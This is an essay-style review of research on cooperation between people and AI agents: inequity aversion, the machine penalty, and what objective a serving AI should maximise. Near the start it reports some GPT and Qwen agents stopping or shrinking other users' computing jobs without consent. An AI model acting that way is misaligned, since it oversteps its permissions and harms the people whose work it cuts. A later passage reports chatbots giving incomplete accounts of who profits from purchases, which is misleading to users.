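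*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence on what happens when a machine acts for each person. It compared teams of AI agents, each serving one user, with a single agent that served everyone. In one of its settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5.

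Much of the gap seems to have had causes other than a social dilemma among the users. In teams of sixteen, most agents never did anything. When the experimenters added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by their value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In another setting, a fully booked clinic, three extra instructions (one was to book the patient before ending the call) raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Poor organisation would explain these results at least as well as conflicting interests.

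Some agents did act against other users. GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Defection in a social dilemma makes the group worse off, so this interference was probably not defection, though it may still have harmed the users whose jobs were stopped.

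### A machine whose points go to nobody

In many experiments the machine tries to maximise points that no person will receive. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviews more than 160 studies that differ drastically in who gets the machine's payoff and in what participants are told about it. If nobody gets that payoff, the machine still plays exactly as Ben's did. It defects, Ann does best by defecting too, and she ends with 1, but the group's welfare no longer means the same thing.

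| Outcome | Points people receive if Ben owns the machine | Points people receive if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 |
| Ann cooperates, machine defects | 5 | 0 |
| Ann defects, machine cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) makes the difference precise by defining a strict form of social dilemma. In this form, a player who cooperates always raises the group's welfare, whatever the others do. Each player earns more by defecting, but all of them prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The middle column of the table meets the welfare condition, because each act of cooperation raises the total, from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 6. The last column, which counts only the points that people receive, does not meet it, because the machine's cooperation raises the total but Ann's lowers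 it, from 5 to 3 or from 1 to 0.

Under this definition, Ann and an unowned machine are not in a social dilemma. The collective good is just Ann's payoff, so she does no wrong by taking all she can. This conclusion depends on how one measures welfare. Willis and colleagues use the sum of everyone's rewards, but point out that a different measure would make different games count as social dilemmas. If only the worst-off player's payoff counts, even a prisoner's dilemma between two people does not meet their definition, because cooperating with a defector lowers the minimum payoff from 1 to 0.

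Ann still has a practical problem. If the game is repeated and the machine returns cooperation, she has a reason to cooperate, but it is the kind of reason she has for putting coins in a vending machine. The designer can solve her problem much more easily than in Ben's case. Switching the machine's objective to Ann's points would raise her payoff from 1 to 5 without making anyone worse off, whereas the same switch in Ben's machine would make Ben lose the 1 point he was getting.

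Designers can build machines that pull people towards an arbitrary goal. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), people used a mouse or a touchscreen to choose a number while a machine chose another, and each had its own cost, which depended on both numbers. One learning algorithm steered the pair to the outcome that was best for the machine, even though the people responded optimally to the costs they saw. If nobody cares about what the machine's cost represents, whatever the person gives up benefits no one.

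All this assumes that the machine has no welfare of its own, which people disputed publicly in late 2026. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), the head of AI at Microsoft, writes that AIs do not feel or suffer and have no innate preferences. He was criticising Anthropic, which says in its published constitution for Claude that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. The disagreement was still going on in December, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). If a machine did have welfare, its losses would matter too, and Ann's game with it could be a real social dilemma. But the machine's points in the game would also have to measure its welfare, and there is no particular reason why they should.

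### A person who compares herself with the machine

Ann may care about the machine's score even though nobody receives it. If her β towards the machine is 0.6, she would rather draw 3–3 than win 5–0, just as she would with a human partner. She gives up 2 points, which only raises a number in a program from 0 to 3.

If the machine maximises its own points, it defects, and its human partner defects in response. She ends with 1 point, though she would have preferred a draw at 3 to any other outcome, even the one in which she gets 5. To her this feels like a dilemma. Someone who counted only the money would say that she lost only points when the machine failed to return her fairness.

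A person's feelings about fairness matter even though the machine has no feelings. An unequal score lowers her utility even when she loses no points, and a machine meant to serve her has to take that into account, just as it would a preference for staples. But her preference doesn't make the machine a second beneficiary. She is the only one who gains or loses, whether or not the machine gives way to her.

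*Human–AI collaboration* gives some reason to think that people have such preferences. In its experiment, people carried out a decision-making task alongside an AI partner, and they generally liked partners less when the gap between their performances was larger. They disliked falling behind more than getting ahead, which is the pattern that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people. But disliking a partner costs no money, so this doesn't establish that anyone would give up money to close the gap.

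Other evidence points the opposite way. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, found that people working with robots performed worse than people working with other people. They attribute this partly to a lack of altruism towards robots when the team shared its pay, and to a lack of envy when each worker was paid by output. Such workers have an α and a β near zero towards the machine, so this case does not arise for them.

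*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. In the running game, someone with that attitude expects to get 5 while the machine gets 0, and is comfortable with that outcome.

### Can a machine with nothing at stake cooperate?

Some writers think that the word "cooperation" is already a mistake here. Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, argues that AI systems bear no responsibility or liability and have no stake in what happens afterwards, so a fluent and helpful chatbot creates an "illusion of cooperation". She proposes that relying on such a system is justified only if

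value of its information − cost of using it − expected loss left with people > 0.

The last term is often large, because institutions place nearly all the risk on the user. Her example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which a lawyer relied on material that a language model had made up. The lawyer faced sanctions, while there was no penalty for the model. Evans, Robbins and Bryson raise the related objection that collaborators have a similar status and are capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility, which machines are not.

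The argument is convincing about responsibility, but it doesn't show that there is no social dilemma. Codreanu calls the invented material in the lawyer's case a defection. "Error" seems a better word, because a defector in the running game gains 2 points by betraying a cooperator and the model gained nothing. Someone else may well have gained, however. Codreanu also describes "structural defectors", organisations that save money by deploying AI without proper checks and leave the risk with their users. She proposes changing the rules so that these organisations bear more of the loss, which makes sense only if the conflict is between the user and the organisation, with the machine standing between them as Ben's machine stood between him and Ann.

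Researchers who build machines for mixed-motive games argue that machines face mixed motives routinely, because a machine that drives, trades or arranges meetings for one person constantly deals with other people and the machines that serve them. Such machines need to be able to cooperate without being exploited. AI's famous victories came in zero-sum games such as chess and Go, and much other work concerns teammates with a shared goal, but some learning algorithms have already managed to cooperate with human partners without being exploited.

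The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they use "cooperate" in different senses. A machine cannot cooperate if that requires shared responsibility, but even a simple program can choose the action that is better for the other player and worse by its own objective, as tit-for-tat did in Axelrod's tournaments. This second sense is enough for a social dilemma, as long as people gain or lose by what the machine does. The machine need not care about the outcome itself, just as an estate agent can be in a prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a seller without caring about the house.

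### What decides a real case

Classifying a real interaction requires finding out who ends up with the machine's gains and losses. When an empty driverless taxi pulls over on a narrow road to let a driver pass, the company loses some of the taxi's working time and the next passenger waits longer. A driver who pushes past is taking something from people, even if only a few seconds each. If the same car were running in a simulator, nobody would lose anything.

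The machine's objective matters separately, because it may not match the owner's interests and because many machines serve more than one person. Take a shopping assistant that works for Ann but earns its maker, Ben, a commission. Suppose it maximises a weighted average of their points, with weight c on Ben's and 1 − c on Ann's. In the running game, if Ann cooperates, the machine also cooperates as long as c is no more than 0.6, because the 3–3 outcome scores 3 on its objective and defecting scores only 5c. If Ann defects, it still cooperates as long as c is no more than 0.8. If Ann cares only about points, she always defects, so up to that level she gets 5 and Ben gets nothing. Above 0.8 the machine defects whatever she does, and they get 1 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome therefore depends on how heavily the machine weighs its owner's interests, as well as on whether it has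 a commercial owner, and users can seldom observe that weight.

A social dilemma also requires the right payoffs. If Ben's machine and Ann both earned most by cooperating, there would be no dilemma, no matter who collected the points.

Ann's beliefs about this don't change who gains or loses, but they can change what she does. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* describes experiments in which people were much more generous to a machine when they knew a human would receive its payoff. Those who were told nothing about the payoff tended to believe whatever suited them. The driver on the narrow road may likewise find it convenient to think nobody is waiting for the taxi.

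## Do people apply their fairness preferences to machines?

People apply some of their fairness preferences to machines, but how strongly depends heavily on who gets the machine's money. For *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis reviewed 160 behavioural studies and found that the instructions in 132 of them did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings. In the other 28, participants were told that the money went to the programmer (two studies), to a person who had nothing to do with the machine (seven), supposedly to the machine itself (14), or to nobody (five).

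A low rate of cooperation in one of those 132 studies is hard to interpret, because participants who took advantage of the machine may have thought nobody lost anything.

### The effect of who gets the money

The three researchers then ran an experiment to see how much the recipient matters. They recruited 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions, and assigned the decision makers at random to six groups. One group had human partners. The other five had a machine as partner. Its earnings went to the programmer, to another participant, to the machine itself or to nobody, or the instructions did not say. (The programmer was one of the researchers, who added the money to the research budget.)

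A third of each group played a dictator game, making 30 choices between two divisions of money, one better for themselves and one better for their partner. The others faced the same choices after a first move by the partner, who could have set the division but left it to them. That move was kind if the partner gave up a higher payoff by making it, and unkind if it deprived the participant of a higher payoff. The machines' first moves imitated those of human participants. One randomly chosen round determined the payment.

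| Who gets the partner's money | Generous choices | β |
|---|---|---|
| A human partner | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| The programmer, through a machine | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Instructions do not say | 14.5% | about 0 |
| The machine | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |

Here β is the weight that participants put on the partner's money when they were ahead. It is the same as the guilt weight in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, because x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy. With a β of 0.35, a person who is ahead will give up about 53p to get a human partner another £1. She will give up about 31p for a machine that earns for a person, and almost nothing for a machine that earns for nobody.

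In the running game, winning 5–0 is worth 5 − 5β to the average participant, which is 3.25 against a human, about 3.8 against a machine that plays for a human, and about 5 against a machine that plays for nobody. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 in each case. She would therefore defect against a cooperator of any kind, but against a human she gains only 0.25 by defecting, so slightly more guilt would make her cooperate.

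Merely placing a machine between two people reduced generous choices by about six percentage points, perhaps because it made the recipient seem more distant. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was the programmer, who had done some work, or an uninvolved participant. Letting the machine "keep" the money did not make people much more generous to it. This fits an earlier survey of 299 people, who on average rated the idea that machines need or want money at 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans.

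Participants did not ignore these machines completely. They were more likely to choose the division that favoured the machine when that division also had the larger total. When it did not, only 3% to 5% of participants chose it, and they may have been confused.

The study's α is the weight participants put on their partner's money when they are behind, so a negative value means envy. Converted to Fehr and Schmidt's α, where a positive value means envy, the estimates were 0.07 towards humans and between −0.04 and 0.12 towards machines. The researchers conclude that people are equally averse to being behind humans and machines. That is true, but these participants were barely averse to being behind either. Their envy was far below Nunnari and Pozzi's average of 0.467, perhaps partly because people show less envy when one person simply picks a split.

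Reciprocity also disappeared when no person profited. With a human partner, participants added 0.13 to the weight on the partner's money after a kind first move and 0.10 after an unkind one, although unkindness should have lowered the weight. The researchers suggest that both increases mostly reflect general goodwill, since every first move counted as either kind or unkind. If so, only the difference of 0.03 is a response to kindness. With the three kinds of machine at the bottom of the table, both changes were around zero or slightly negative.

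A statistical model sorted participants into three types. One type dislikes being ahead and returns kindness. It made up 73% of participants with human partners and 52% to 58% of those whose machine earned money for a person. Another type, which the researchers call "spiteful", prefers the partner to have less. Its share rose from 11% with human partners to 41% when the machine kept its money and 55% when nobody got the money. The label is rather strong, because few people in the last two conditions gave up their own money to reduce the machine's.

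Participants who did not know who would receive the machine's money behaved much like those whose machine kept it. Afterwards, 42% of the uninformed participants wrote that nobody got the money, and 4% that the experimenters kept it. Among 150 other people who read the same instructions without playing, the figures were 18% and 21%. The players had a motive to believe that nobody got the money, because this belief let them take the larger share with a clear conscience. In most of the literature, what participants believe about the recipient may be an excuse for their behaviour as well as a cause of it.

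### The machine penalty

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, which psychologists call the machine penalty. One explanation is that people expect machines to be selfish. Another is that people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations against each other in *Algorithm exploitation*.

In nine experiments, participants played an anonymous human or an AI. The first four were one-shot games in which each point was worth 2 cents. The AI copied the choices of human players, and the experimenters told participants that its developers wanted it to reason like a human. They also asked participants what they expected their partner to do.

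| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The differences in expectations could all be due to chance. The differences in behaviour are clear in three rows, and by far the largest is among second movers in the trust game. In this version, the first mover could end the game with 30 points each or let the second mover choose between 70 each and taking 100 while the first mover got nothing. A second mover who dislikes being ahead shares if her β is at least 0.3, because taking 100 is then worth 100 − 100β to her, which is no more than 70. Three-quarters of second movers shared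 with a human, but only a third shared with an AI that had trusted them in the same way. Mistrust cannot explain this difference, because second movers already knew what their partner had done.

First movers could not exploit anyone, and trusting was in their own interest if they expected the second mover to share. They trusted humans and machines about equally often.

The penalty was smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs were 100, 70, 30 and 0 and the guilt threshold was again 0.3. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. So more than half passed up 30 points rather than exploit a machine they expected to cooperate.

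Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt to check whether people simply want to beat machines. Two cooperators got 100 points each, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 50 and left the cooperator with 0. Someone who wanted to finish ahead might have preferred the second outcome, but 91% of those who expected the AI to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 98% of those who expected a human to cooperate. The researchers attributed this gap to lower confidence in the prediction. But the test rules out only an extreme wish to win, because a player who defected gave up 50 points for a lead of 50, which would appeal only to someone who valued each point of lead at least as much as a point of her own.

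In the later experiments, Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and chicken with a different description of the AI, then used a new game in which participants knew for certain that their partner had been kind to them. They also found that people felt guilty after exploiting a human but not after exploiting an AI. *People do not feel guilty about exploiting machines*, by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, had reported the same result in 2016. Guilt and β both fall when the partner is a machine, but guilt is an emotion, whereas β measures what people give up to avoid being ahead, whatever they feel.

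The penalty creates a problem for honest designers. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) studied repeated games in which an algorithm could get people to cooperate as long as they thought it was human. According to Karpus and colleagues, cooperation collapsed once people knew they were dealing with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, because a bot that discloses what it is gets worse results for both sides.

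The participants in those experiments did not know who would receive the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* suggests that it might therefore help if a machine that discloses that it is a machine also named the person who profits from its work. The sharing rates above support the idea, although they come from one-shot choices. Companies have seldom disclosed this information. When the researchers asked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023 whether to buy its premium version, it encouraged them to do so and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT replied that payments did not benefit it personally but did not mention that they benefited OpenAI.

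### Revenge on a machine

People who feel no guilt towards a machine can still be angry with it. Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which people judged that machines had done wrong and punished them for it. According to Dolan's *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (2026), more than 6,000 people took part, and participants gave up their own money to retaliate just as often against unfair machines as against unfair humans.

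Punishing a machine may be less satisfying than punishing a human. In the first main study, people who punished a machine had a weaker sense that justice had been done, but later studies reproduced only some of this result. Eng and Yam tested two possible reasons, that punishment is partly a message to the wrongdoer and partly a way of making the wrongdoer suffer. A machine is a poor target for both. However, Dolan reports that people's sense of justice grew stronger when the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers.

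These results seem to conflict with von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's experiment, which found no negative reciprocity towards machines, but the provocations were different. An "unkind" machine in that experiment had passed up a division that would have paid the participant more, and participants decided in advance how they would respond to each possible first move. That offence is mild and rather abstract. Eng and Yam's participants were responding to treatment they saw as wrong, which is more likely to make people angry. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has yet varied both the seriousness of the offence and the recipient of the money in the same experiment.

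### Machines in groups

The machine penalty also appears in groups. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with contributions multiplied by 1.6. The experimenters told some participants that their three partners were machines, but every player was human. Real machines might have played differently, so the deception ensured that any difference came from what people believed about their partners.

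The researchers estimated how much less people contributed per round when they thought that their partners were machines:

| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Pay to reward or to punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

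Rewards and punishments each raised contributions both in human groups and in groups with supposed machines, but the gap between the two closed only when participants had both tools. Having both tools rather than one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in the groups with supposed machines. It produced no improvement in the human groups, where the point estimate was a fall of 1 token, so the gap closed partly because contributions in those groups did not rise.

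Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people reacted to rewards. Players who had earned two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing how little would still earn a reward. With human partners, they kept their contributions steady. The decline disappeared when the partners could also punish, though players rarely did. The researchers noticed this pattern only after examining the data, so they present the explanation as exploratory.

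A single machine among several people seems to make little difference to how much they contribute. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot, with 100 tokens per player each round. The experimenters described the bot as a human or as an AI, and it always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Contributions fell from about 40–50 tokens to about 30–40, as they usually do in such games. Groups told that the bot was an AI gave 0.4 tokens less on average, and the data rule out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction.

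The researchers had predicted a machine penalty, and they think it did not appear because players saw only the group's total and could not tell who had given what. The payoffs may also matter. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and split them equally among the four players, so each token returned 0.375 to every player. The two other people together received 0.75 and the bot received 0.375, so a participant who didn't care about the bot could withhold money from it only by withholding twice as much from the people. Makovi and colleagues also found no penalty in groups whose members believed that only one or two of their three partners were machines.

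### Repeated games with conversation

Cooperation with a machine can be very high when people can talk to it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another. Without conversation, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round to 85%.

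Another group of participants played each other and chatted before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance that faded in the last three games. So there was no machine penalty. But the experiment had no human pairs who played without chatting, so it does not establish that conversation removed a penalty.

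It also does not show that people felt guilty about exploiting the chatbot. Even a purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate in this game. A player who defects gains 7 points at once, but if the partner then defects for good, the player loses 13 points in each later round, and four more rounds follow on average. People could expect the AI to cooperate, since it did so at the start of at least nine games in ten and rarely defected first. A chat before play may simply have helped people see that both sides intended to cooperate.

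The participants' strategies differed depending on whether their partner was a human or the AI. When they could chat every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a human (40%) but did not appear against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI was unconditional cooperation (40%, compared with 15% against a human). People may have been more trusting or forgiving towards the AI, but Anwar and Georgalos point out that defection was rare, and a player who would retaliate looks the same as one who would not if the partner never defects.

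### Does guilt weaken while envy persists?

There is good evidence that people's inequity aversion has a smaller β towards machines than towards other people, though it is less clear that α stays the same. The evidence for the smaller β includes both choices about money and what people say they feel. Chugunova and Sele's review of 138 papers also found weaker emotional responses to machines. Makovi and colleagues' participants took fewer opportunities to reward supposed machines than supposed humans (47% against 73% when rewards were the only tool).

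Much of the fall in β, though, seems to occur because no person gains from the machine's earnings. In von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's experiment, β fell by less than a third when the machine earned for somebody. It reached zero only when the machine earned for nobody or when participants did not know whether it earned for anyone. A designer who estimates people's guilt from how they treat a machine that earns for nobody will underestimate their guilt towards a machine's owner.

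The evidence that α stays the same is much weaker. The one experiment that estimated it the same way for humans and machines found almost no envy towards either. The two studies in the previous section of people working alongside machines disagree. In one, people disliked partners who outperformed them, but the other found a lack of envy towards robots.

Chicken offers another indirect test. In Karpus and colleagues' version, a player who expects her partner to defect can give way, earning 20 points to her partner's 100, or hold firm, leaving both with nothing. Giving way puts her 80 points behind, so she should hold firm if her α is above 0.25. Their counts imply that 21 of the 34 people who expected a human to defect gave way, as did 16 of the 30 who expected an AI to defect. If people felt no envy towards machines, they should have given way to the AI more often. They did so slightly less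 often, but the groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

Eng and Yam found that people retaliated as often against machines as against humans. This may not be strong support for a persistent α, because Marczyk's experiment, described earlier, suggests that people punish mainly because they resent harm, not because they dislike having less. In Makovi and colleagues' groups, people also punished supposed machines about as often as humans (4% and 2% of opportunities when punishment was the only tool), although punishment was too rare for a reliable comparison.

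A readiness to retaliate is therefore more likely to carry over to machines than envy in Fehr and Schmidt's sense. A partner who envies the machine will object to a 5–0 loss however it came about, whereas one who retaliates may accept the machine's higher score if it arose by luck and punish the same score if the machine defected on her to get it. Either partner may feel little guilt about winning 5–0 herself.

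### How machines affect people's treatment of each other

Someone whom a machine has treated badly might also treat the next person they meet worse. Harrell and Traeger (2025), cited by Anwar and Georgalos, found that behaviour towards bots spills over into later games between people. Eng and Yam ran a supplemental study on whether people who get little satisfaction from punishing a machine take out their anger on bystanders, but this displaced aggression is not among their main conclusions.

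Mutzner and colleagues tested for a related effect. After the group game, each participant played a single prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group. Those who had played alongside an "AI" cooperated about as often as those who had played alongside a "human", including when the bot had contributed nothing. This is only a weak test of the effects of unfair treatment, because participants never saw individual contributions and so could not know that the bot had contributed nothing.

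Machines can make people less cooperative with each other without treating anybody unfairly. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied groups in which some members could consult an AI before deciding. Members without this option gave less in a public goods game merely because they knew others had it. They also put less effort into a "weakest-link" game, in which the group's result depends on whoever does least. They felt more socially distant from members who might use AI and expected less of them. The share of people who match their contributions to those of others stayed about the same, so the AI seems to have changed what participants expected from each other more than their willingness to return cooperation.

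## What should the machine maximise?

People care less about a machine's winnings than about another person's, and they care least when no person receives them. This helps predict how Ann will treat a machine, but the designer still has to decide what the machine should maximise. There are five main candidates, written here with x for what Ann gets and y for what the machine gets.

- **Ann's money.** The machine maximises x.
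- **Ann's utility.** The machine maximises x minus Ann's penalties for envy and guilt, using her own α and β.
- **The sum.** The machine maximises x + y.
- **The product of gains.** The machine works out how much better off each side is than it would be without an agreement, and multiplies the two gains. Economists call the outcome with the highest product the Nash bargaining solution.
- **The worse-off party's payoff.** The machine maximises whichever of x and y is smaller.

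(A machine could also maximise y alone, which would make it an ordinary selfish player.)

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes an objective called "altruistic regret", which is close to the second candidate. Its benchmark is the partner's lowest payoff among the equilibria that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody. The machine tries to minimise how far the partner falls short of that benchmark. Since the benchmark does not depend on what the machine does, this amounts to maximising the partner's payoff, which may or may not include fairness, depending on how the designer defines it. According to the paper, outcomes that are good for the partner should also be good for the machine, at least in practical cooperation tasks. The running game is an exception if Ann cares only about points, because her best outcome, 5–0, is the machine's worst.

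### The running game

Suppose that Ann's α and β are both 0.5, and that without an agreement both sides would defect and get 1 each. The table gives each outcome's score under the five objectives, with the highest in bold.

| Outcome (Ann–machine) | Ann's money | Ann's utility | Sum | Product of gains | Worse-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3–3) | 3 | **3** | **6** | **4** | **3** |
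| Only the machine cooperates (5–0) | **5** | 2.5 | 5 | ruled out | 0 |
| Only Ann cooperates (0–5) | 0 | −2.5 | 5 | ruled out | 0 |
| Both defect (1–1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The bargaining solution rules out the two middle outcomes because one side would do worse than without an agreement.

Only a machine that maximises Ann's money aims for 5–0, letting her exploit it. A machine that maximises her utility aims for 3–3, but only because her β is above 0.4, so it protects its owner only as far as Ann cares about him. In von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's experiment, the average β was below 0.4 even when the machine earned money for a person. A machine that maximised the average participant's utility would therefore aim for 5–0, even when a person would lose money as a result.

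The table ranks outcomes, but the machine controls only its own move. If Ann cooperates, the machine cooperates under all five objectives. If she defects, it still cooperates under the first three (under the second, only if her β is below 0.8), but defects under the last two. A selfish Ann can therefore defect and get 5 while a machine that maximises the sum gets 0, for a total of 5 instead of a possible 6. If the machine instead maximises the product of gains or the worse-off party's payoff, and Ann moves first, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. Ann may take the machine's response for a sense of fairness, but Yasseri and colleagues point out that responding to a partner is different from feeling an obligation to her.

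A machine that maximises the sum could avoid being exploited by choosing a general rule instead of judging each move separately. The economist John Harsanyi draws this distinction for people in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. An "act utilitarian" takes everyone else's behaviour as given and picks the single act with the best total result. A "rule utilitarian" picks the best general rule, assuming that everybody will know it. In his example, breaking one promise may do slightly more good than harm, but if everyone knew that people broke promises whenever this was so, nobody could rely on a promise. In the running game, the rule "cooperate only with cooperators" gives a selfish first mover a reason to cooperate, which raises the total from 5 to 6.

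### A choice that separates the objectives

Now suppose that the machine alone chooses between two options. Option A gives Ann 6 and the machine 12, and option B gives them 5 each. If they would get nothing without an agreement, the scores are:

| Objective | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's money | 6 | 5 | A |
| Ann's utility (α = 0.5) | 3 | 5 | B |
| Sum | 18 | 10 | A |
| Product of gains | 72 | 25 | A |
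| Worse-off party's payoff | 6 | 5 | A |

Option A pays both sides more. Ann's utility is the only one of the five scores that can fall when the machine's payoff rises, and here it falls enough that she prefers B. She is 6 points behind in option A, so she prefers B whenever her α is above 1/6. Nunnari and Pozzi found an average α between people well above 1/6, but von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's estimates of α towards machines were all below it, so A would be better for their average participant.

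Envy has the same effect in other choices. Suppose Ann feels envy but no guilt, and picks the outcome that pays her less. Her only possible reason is that it leaves her less far behind, which requires the other side to lose even more than she does. So whenever envy leads her to accept less money, both sides lose. If β is below 1, guilt never has this effect, because a person who is ahead values the other side's points as well as her own.

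Maximising the sum, the product or the worse-off party's payoff gives the same result in both tables, but the three can conflict. Suppose the alternative to 5 each is 1 for Ann and 10 for the machine. The sum is higher for the unequal option (11 against 10), but the product and the worse-off party's payoff are higher for 5 each. If the alternative is instead 4 for Ann and 12 for the machine, the product is also higher for the unequal option (48 against 25), and only the worse-off party's payoff is higher for 5 each.

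Xu and colleagues object to maximising the sum of payoffs because it can require extreme sacrifices. Taken strictly, it could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, since the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They prefer to maximise the product of payoffs, which they do by maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms. Under this objective, doubling one side's payoff exactly offsets halving the other's, so a big gain counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot.

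The product has a technical weakness, because it depends on where zero is. Xu and colleagues consider a player who adds some fraction of the logarithm of the partner's payoff to the logarithm of its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with a cooperator if the fraction is at least

log(T/R) / log(R/S).

The formula requires payoffs above zero, and in the running game S is 0. Adding 1 point to every payoff means the player needs a fraction of 0.29, while adding 10 points raises that to 0.55, even though the differences between the payoffs stay the same. Nash bargaining avoids this problem by measuring each side's gains relative to what it would get without an agreement. But somebody then has to decide what each side would get, and a side that can do well on its own gets a better deal.

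### Fairness that benefits nobody

If nobody collects the machine's points, a 3–3 draw gives Ann 2 fewer points than a 5–0 win and benefits no one else. This seems a good reason to maximise her money and let her win.

The natural reply is that the 2 points are hers to give up. Harsanyi defends a principle of "preference autonomy", on which the final test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. He means her "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a suitable state of mind. Her "manifest" preferences, the ones her behaviour reveals, may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he calls the true preferences "informed". His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants a drug that won't help because he thinks it is the best one.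 Ron's informed preference is for the drug that works.

Ann could be making the same kind of mistake. Her behaviour overstates her informed β if she goes easy on the machine because she wrongly thinks somebody gets its points, and understates it if she wrongly assumes that nobody does. A machine should therefore tell its partner who gets its points before it draws conclusions from how she plays.

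Correcting the mistake removes most of the objection. People who know that nobody benefits have an average β of about zero, so maximising their utility gives them 5–0 anyway. Some people may still want the draw. Harsanyi argues that people want to actually achieve things, not just believe they have. Raising a number in a program can't achieve fairness to another person, but it can even out a lopsided score, so a draw is worth giving up points for if that is all someone wants.

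The machine should let her have the draw. Harsanyi would allow people to use force to stop someone from harming herself only if the harm was intolerable, and losing 2 points is not. He does think people may refuse to help someone harm herself, just as nobody is obliged to buy an alcoholic another drink. But it would be hard to say that a machine was serving her if it insisted on losing 5–0 when she knew the facts and wanted a draw.

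So if nobody collects the points, the best objective is Ann's informed utility, and for most people maximising that will be the same as maximising their money. If Ben collects them, the objection does not apply, because the draw takes 2 points from Ann and gives Ben 3.

### Levelling down

Option B is a harder case because it leaves both sides with less money. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for removing an inequality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anybody. The standard example is blinding the sighted so that they see no better than the blind.

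The philosopher Derek Parfit (2012) uses such cases against people who hold that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, levelling down must make things better in at least one way, even when it is worse for some people and better for no one. Many people find this absurd. Moderate egalitarians reply that they never recommend levelling down, because the losses always outweigh the gain in equality. Parfit thinks this reply is not enough, because a theory can give the right verdict overall and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection.

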